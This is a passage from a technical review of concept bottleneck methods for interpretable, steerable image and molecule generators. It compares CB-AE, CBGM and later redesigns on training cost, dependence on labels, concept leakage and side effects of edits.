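| StyleGAN2, V100-hours | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| DDPM, V100-hours | 240 | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| StyleGAN2, trainable parameters (millions) | 24.77 | 1.64 | 0.79 |

Most of the CBGM times are estimates. Kulkarni and colleagues timed the released CBGM code for the basic GAN, but no code was available for the other generators, so they used the time it takes to train those without a bottleneck. These estimates probably don't overstate CBGM's training time, since its extra layers and losses are unlikely to shorten training. Ismail and colleagues themselves report 240 V100-hours for a diffusion model, but they trained it on a different dataset of selected web images with 155 concepts.

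The savings depend heavily on already having a trained generator. The CB-AE's 14 hours don't include training the StyleGAN2 it attaches to. Starting from nothing would take about 64 hours, 50 for the generator and 14 for the CB-AE, compared with an estimated 50 for CBGM. For DDPM, the total would be about 270 hours, compared with 240 for CBGM. The post-hoc method saves time for someone who downloads a trained generator or wants to try several lists of concepts on the same one. With StyleGAN2, a second list would take another 14 hours using the CB-AE, compared with another 50 using CBGM.

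Neither kind of intervention slows image generation by much. Kulkarni and colleagues timed StyleGAN2 on batches of 64 images. The original model took 170.0 milliseconds per batch, and generating a batch with a swap took 170.3. With a 50-round search, it took 226.0 milliseconds, about a third longer than the original. A 10-round search steers about as well and took 181.7 milliseconds.

### How much the results depend on labels

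The abstract promises methods that need "minimal to no concept supervision", but the steering scores above come from experiments with the fully supervised pseudo-labels. To test cheaper sources, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the CB-AE on StyleGAN2 faces three times:

| Source of pseudo-labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Steerability, swap (%) | Steerability, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifiers | 86.04 | 40.27 | 61.66 |
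| CLIP adapted with 128 labelled photographs (TIP) | 76.08 | 21.51 | 38.73 |
| CLIP alone | 67.26 | 20.61 | 29.23 |

With CLIP alone, steerability fell by about half for both kinds of intervention. Adding 128 labelled photographs recovered about half of the lost concept accuracy and improved the search by nearly ten points, but barely helped swapping. With these photographs added, a CB-AE trained on 40 concepts did about as well on the original eight as one trained on only those eight.

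The label-free version works, but there is little evidence that it steers better than CBGM. It reached 20.6% with swapping. CBGM reached 25.6%, though on a different generator and in an easier-to-label version of the comparison, where it had the true labels. Newer CLIP-type models might narrow the gap, as Kulkarni and colleagues suggest.

CBGM can also work with fewer labels than the comparison implies. When Ismail and colleagues trained a GAN version on all of CelebA's images but with concept labels for only about 20% of them, it was as steerable as the fully labelled version. That still means labelling tens of thousands of faces.

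Label quality also affects how much the CB-AE's training losses contribute. Kulkarni and colleagues removed different combinations of three losses: image reconstruction (L_r2) and the two intervention losses, which check the edited image (L_i1) and the edited latent (L_i2). They always kept the concept and latent reconstruction losses.

| Optional losses in use | Steerability, CLIP labels (%) | FID, CLIP labels | Steerability, supervised labels (%) | FID, supervised labels |
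|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.01 | 11.06 | 33.41 | 15.18 |
| L_r2 | 6.51 | 9.88 | 38.68 | 11.27 |
| L_r2 and L_i1 | 9.98 | 12.42 | 38.84 | 12.72 |
| L_r2 and L_i2 | 13.03 | 13.62 | 36.95 | 18.57 |
| All three | 20.61 | 12.82 | 40.27 | 9.52 |

With CLIP's labels, the two intervention losses together raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6% and concept accuracy from 59.3% to 67.3%, but image quality got worse. With supervised labels, the losses added only 1.6 points of steerability, and image quality improved.

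The small effect with supervised labels is surprising, because only these losses train the decoder on edited concept vectors. Apparently the decoder learned most of what it needed without these losses. One possible reason is that accurate concept logits help rebuild the latent from so few numbers, so the decoder comes to rely on the logits anyway. Kulkarni and colleagues report one score per version and no measure of spread, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

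### Did people agree with the classifiers?

Nearly all of these results rely on how a classifier labeled the images. To check those labels, Kulkarni and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants saw ten images at a time and were asked to click on those that matched a concept. Three people looked at each set, and the study covered about 100 images per concept and method. Participants had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks, and they received $0.05 per set, according to the appendix.

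The study used faces generated by StyleGAN2 and two concepts, smiling and gender. To test steerability, the researchers mixed edited images with unedited ones that lacked the concept, so that clicking on every image would not be mistaken for agreement.

| Measure and method | Smiling: classifier (%) | Smiling: people (%) | Gender: classifier (%) | Gender: people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, CB-AE | 92.38 | 86.35 | 100.0 | 94.06 |
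| Concept accuracy, CC | 89.47 | 80.35 | 96.96 | 96.30 |
| Steerability, CB-AE with swap | 65.90 | 77.27 | 17.02 | 17.73 |
| Steerability, CB-AE with search | 76.59 | 78.72 | 42.85 | 41.50 |
| Steerability, CC with search | 77.36 | 77.36 | 26.92 | 19.87 |

For gender, the steerability rows cover only edits towards "female". People and classifiers agreed that these edits usually failed and that edits to add a smile usually worked. They disagreed most about smiles after a swap, where people's judgments gave a success rate 11 points higher than the classifier's. With only about 100 images, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. But people rated concept accuracy lower than the classifiers did in all four cases.

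This supports the use of classifiers for smiling and gender, concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues chose because they are easy to recognise. It supports the averages less strongly, because they also include concepts such as "attractive" and "high cheekbones", which Ismail and colleagues had left out of their own manual check as too subjective. The user study included no CBGM images, so it can't confirm the lead over that method. Participants also judged only whether the target concept was present, so an edit that added a smile but also changed the person's hair would still have counted as a success.

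## Whether the image depends on the named concepts: later tests and redesigns

If a swap turns a neutral face into a smiling one, the named part of the CB-AE's bottleneck must have influenced the image. It is harder to tell how much the rest of the face depends on named concepts, because the decoder also receives the 40 numbers with no assigned meaning. Later papers question whether a bottleneck containing such numbers can explain an image, and several propose replacements.

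### The dispute over the unnamed numbers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *EnCoBo*, a revised version of CoCo-Bot, that the CB-AE relies on "auxiliary visual cues". Users can't see what these cues contain, so they can't predict what else will change when they edit a concept.

Kulkarni and colleagues have a partial answer. Their intervention losses discourage the embedding from storing the named concepts, and a few units have a recognisable meaning, such as earrings. But the losses work only indirectly, and a user can't learn from those few units what the others contain.

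CBGM has an unknown channel because a generator needs some information beyond the named concepts. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so a generator that used nothing else could produce only 256 different faces.

EnCoBo replaces the CB-AE's decoder with an energy function, which assigns a number to every latent. The lower the number, the more probable the latent:

p(v) = exp(−E(v)) / Z

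Here v is the latent and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each concept has its own energy, and the total is their sum. Training works as follows:

1. The first half of StyleGAN2 produces a latent v, and a classifier labels the resulting image with the concepts.
2. The procedure mixes v with random noise ε to get v_t = √α_t · v + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where α_t sets how much of the original latent remains.
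3. The energy function learns to have a gradient at v_t that matches the noise, by minimising ½‖ε − ∇E(v_t)‖². A separate loss trains the energies to agree with the concept labels.

To generate an image, the method starts from a random latent and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the total energy. The user gives each wanted concept a weight of 1 and each negated concept a weight of −0.001. The negative weight is so close to zero that negating a concept is almost the same as leaving out its energy.

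*EnCoBo* removes the separate unnamed channel but still uses unnamed information. The paper says all information flows solely through explicit concepts, but if that were literally true, this method would also be limited to 256 faces. The image must also depend on the random starting latent, and each concept's energy function takes the whole noisy latent as input.

Its measured advantage in reading concepts is small for faces and larger for birds. Kim and colleagues ran both methods on StyleGAN2:

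| | Faces: concept accuracy (%) | Faces: FID | Birds: concept accuracy (%) | Birds: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-AE | 74.38 | 9.77 | 75.56 | 8.37 |
| EnCoBo | 75.70 | 6.47 | 82.42 | 5.37 |

The July version, CoCo-Bot, had an FID of 9.74 on faces, practically the same as the CB-AE's, so the improvement in quality came with the revision. The 1.3-point gain in accuracy on faces is much smaller than the nearly 12-point difference between the scores the two papers report for the CB-AE itself.

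Neither measure addresses the objection to the embedding, because a model can identify concepts accurately and generate realistic faces while relying heavily on unnamed information. To show that edits change only the chosen concept, *EnCoBo* gives example pictures but no success rates. A more direct test would train a classifier to detect smiles from the CB-AE's 40 unnamed numbers alone. If it succeeded, the embedding would contain information that belongs in the named part.

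### Leakage through the named concepts

The values of the named concepts can also carry information besides whether each concept is present, a problem called concept leakage. Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, argue that existing generative bottlenecks are susceptible to it because their concepts are "soft", meaning they take values on a continuous scale. A network could, for example, learn to use 0.91 for a smiling person with dark hair and 0.97 for one with fair hair. Both values mean "smiling", but later layers could use the difference to set the hair colour, so a user who edits the smile may also change the hair.

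The CB-AE's two logits per concept can also carry information that the concepts don't name. The softmax probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 2.3 and −1.2 give "smiling" a probability of 97%, and so do logits of 5.3 and 1.8. The concept loss is the same for both pairs, but the decoder receives the logits themselves, so its output can differ. The sum of each pair can therefore act as another unnamed number, and swapping the logits doesn't change it. With eight binary concepts, the bottleneck has eight such sums in addition to the 40 numbers of the embedding. This doesn't prove that a trained CB-AE uses the sums, but the concept loss doesn't prevent it.

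Martínez-García and colleagues propose a layer called VHCB with "hard" concepts, which are either on or off. This removes small differences, such as 0.91 versus 0.97. The layer is also probabilistic, which lets a user generate an image directly from a list of concepts instead of generating one and then editing it. In tests of turning concepts on and off, they found that VHCB consistently improved steerability.

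### How much a small bottleneck can carry

The CB-AE's narrow bottleneck restricts how much unnamed information can get through, but work on classifiers suggests that this restriction may be weaker than it seems. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks built from real concepts gave only slightly better classification than bottlenecks of the same size built from random numbers.

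They explain this by the structure of a network's activations. An activation vector may have d entries, but if the entries vary together, the vectors lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, m. In the simplest case the surface is flat, and every activation vector a equals Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. A random bottleneck computes c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix and σ is a function that can be undone. If the bottleneck has at least m units, the next layer can recover the activations exactly:

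a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which here reverses the multiplication by PU. The model can then apply the original classifier to a, so it reaches the same answer as before without using any meaningful concept. Under these assumptions, m units are enough, whereas the error bound in the theorem of Srivastava and colleagues reached zero only when the bottleneck had d units.

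This study tested classifiers rather than the CB-AE, but its argument applies in part. The CB-AE's decoder trains together with the encoder, so it can adapt to meaningless concepts, even though the second half of the generator is frozen and can't. Good reconstructions from 56 numbers are therefore little evidence that the decoder uses the concepts as a person would understand them.

Interventions give better evidence. Swapping the "smiling" logits produced smiles in most of the StyleGAN2 faces, as judged by both classifiers and people, which would rarely happen if the decoder's output didn't depend on those logits. The evidence is much weaker for birds on the same type of generator, where only about a tenth of swaps succeeded.

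Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a concept layer on abstract patterns and applied it to pictures of simple objects. It was 98% accurate on the patterns but 77% accurate on the objects. The model's final answers for the objects were 21% accurate under the correct rule but 100% accurate with an adaptable final layer, which again hid the concept layer's errors.

The CB-AE's encoder partly avoids this problem because it trains on latents from the generator it will be used with. Its supervised pseudo-labels are more vulnerable to it, since they come from classifiers trained on photographs but applied to generated images. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimated the mismatch between two sets of images by training another classifier to tell them apart. Their estimate correlated with the concept layer's errors at above 0.9 and required no concept labels for the new images. A developer could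 use the same method to compare photographs with a generator's output before relying on the pseudo-labels.

### Side effects on other concepts

The steerability score and the user study both measure only whether the target concept appears. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure changes outside the known concepts. It also doesn't penalise changes to the other named concepts.

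Balaji and colleagues measured some of these side effects in generated molecules. They used QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 organic molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen. The concepts were structural features, such as a ring of four atoms, which software can detect exactly, so neither training nor scoring depended on a classifier's predictions. They compared a conditional generator, which takes the wanted features as input, a version of CBGM, and a CC attached to a frozen generator. They didn't test a CB-AE.

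For each feature, they selected 1,000 latents whose molecules lacked it and tried to add it. They then checked whether the feature had appeared and whether the other listed features had stayed the same. They used sets of 10 and 35 features. In one version they chose "balanced" features, each present in about half of the molecules, and in another they also required the features to be uncorrelated.

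| Feature set | Target added (%): conditional | CBGM | CC | Others unchanged (%): conditional | CBGM | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, balanced | 16.1 | 32.0 | 18.8 | 78.2 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| 10, uncorrelated | 25.1 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| 35, balanced | 15.4 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 79.2 | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| 35, uncorrelated | 15.1 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 70.7 |

The conditional generator preserved the other features best on all four sets, both when adding features and when removing them. With the CC, about a third of the other features changed. Allowing the search to move further from the original latent improved steerability but changed more of the other features, so a steerability score alone can make a more disruptive search look better.

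Part of the difficulty is specific to molecules. Balaji and colleagues counted a chemically invalid result as a failed edit, and only 74% of the original generator's molecules were valid even without edits. Some combinations of features are also impossible or very unusual, so they ran a further test in which each method aimed for the most similar combination in the training data that included the target. CBGM then changed the target more successfully than the conditional generator on every set. The CC did much worse than before, adding the target only 5% to 9% of the time, while its score for the other features rose to between 82% and 87%. The search probably changed many of these molecules too little.

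The CC predicted the features more accurately than CBGM on all four sets, by 1 to 6 percentage points, but was worse at adding them on three. Its accuracy was still only 64% to 77%, and a search that relies on inaccurate predictions can easily go in the wrong direction.

Balaji and colleagues suspect that concept leakage explains why the two methods didn't do consistently better, and they blame the leakage on the simple network that computes the concepts. They didn't test this explanation. It fits CBGM better than the CC, because CBGM's later layers can use hidden information in the concept values, while with a CC the generator computes the molecule directly from the latent, without a bottleneck that could leak information.

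### Moving the bottleneck in diffusion models

A bottleneck inside a diffusion model has to work at many denoising steps. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* (ICLR 2026) argues that inserted bottlenecks therefore suit single-step generators such as GANs better, and that in diffusion models they are limited in both steering and interpreting the whole denoising process.

The 2025 scores are mostly consistent with this. CBGM steered less well on diffusion models than on basic GANs in all three comparisons. Swapping with the CB-AE succeeded about half as often on diffusion models as on basic GANs for faces, but somewhat more often for birds. These generators also differ in other ways, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

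The proposed alternative, CBDiffuse, builds on latent diffusion, in which the model denoises a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. CBDiffuse organises this compressed version into channels that correspond to concepts, and masks concepts during training. The concepts are therefore part of what the model denoises, whereas in the CB-AE they affect only the noise estimates, and only after timestep 400. CBDiffuse steered better than earlier methods on CelebA-HQ and CUB. However, the diffusion model has to learn the new latent space, so a developer can't simply attach CBDiffuse to a finished generator as with a CB-AE.

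### Combining named and discovered concepts

Kulkarni and Weng's own follow-up, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE), keeps a large set of units outside the user's list but tries to make them understandable. Kulkarni and colleagues published it at CVPR 2026. It modifies the sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose 65,536 units they scored for matching and steering. The SAE turns activations v into the list z, and z into rebuilt activations v̂:

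z = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b is a list of constants, and σ keeps most entries of z at zero. Training reduces the difference between v and v̂. Nobody chooses in advance which concepts the units will represent.

The SAE worked on activations from CLIP's image encoder. Only 19% of its units were above average on both scores. Although the SAE trained on ImageNet, it also had no unit for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists made for that dataset. To address both problems, Kulkarni and colleagues build the CB-SAE in three steps:

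1. They add each unit's interpretability and steerability scores, keep the 30,000 units with the highest totals, and delete the rest.
2. They add a new unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining units don't already represent.
3. They train only the new units and leave the old ones frozen.

Three losses train the new units. A reconstruction loss makes them restore information lost with the deleted units. An interpretability loss makes the encoder's concept values match CLIP's scores for the image. A steerability loss sends the rebuilt activations back through the encoder and compares the resulting concept values with the same CLIP scores. It trains only the decoder.

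The steerability loss doesn't depend on a particular generator, so the same CB-SAE can steer both text and images. But the loss is a weaker test than the CB-AE's intervention losses, because it involves no edited concept and no generated image. The encoder may detect the right concept in activations that don't cause a generator to depict it.

To test image generation, Kulkarni and colleagues used UnCLIP, a model that generates a new picture from CLIP's encoding of an existing one. They switched on one unit at a time and compared the result with the 16 images that activated the unit most. Steerability was on average only 2.1% higher than with the original SAE, rising from 0.642 to 0.659 on one measure and from 0.654 to 0.664 on the other. Interpretability was 34.3% higher. These are relative increases, whereas the 2025 paper reports percentage points. Steerability improved more in two vision-language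 models, by 27.5% and 14.0%.

Separate scores for the different groups of units, from one of the vision-language models, help explain where the gains came from:

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original SAE units | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted units | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept units | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

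The whole rise in average steerability comes from deleting the worst units, which doesn't improve any individual unit. The kept units average 0.263 on their own, and adding the new ones lowers that slightly. The new units give users concepts that were missing, and they match their names best, but they steer less well than the kept units.

Like the CB-AE's unnamed embedding, the kept units carry information that the user's list leaves out. But each unit now has a name, which CLIP-Dissect assigns by comparing the unit's activity with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts. Users can inspect these names, although they are estimates made after training. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how reliable CLIP-Dissect is.
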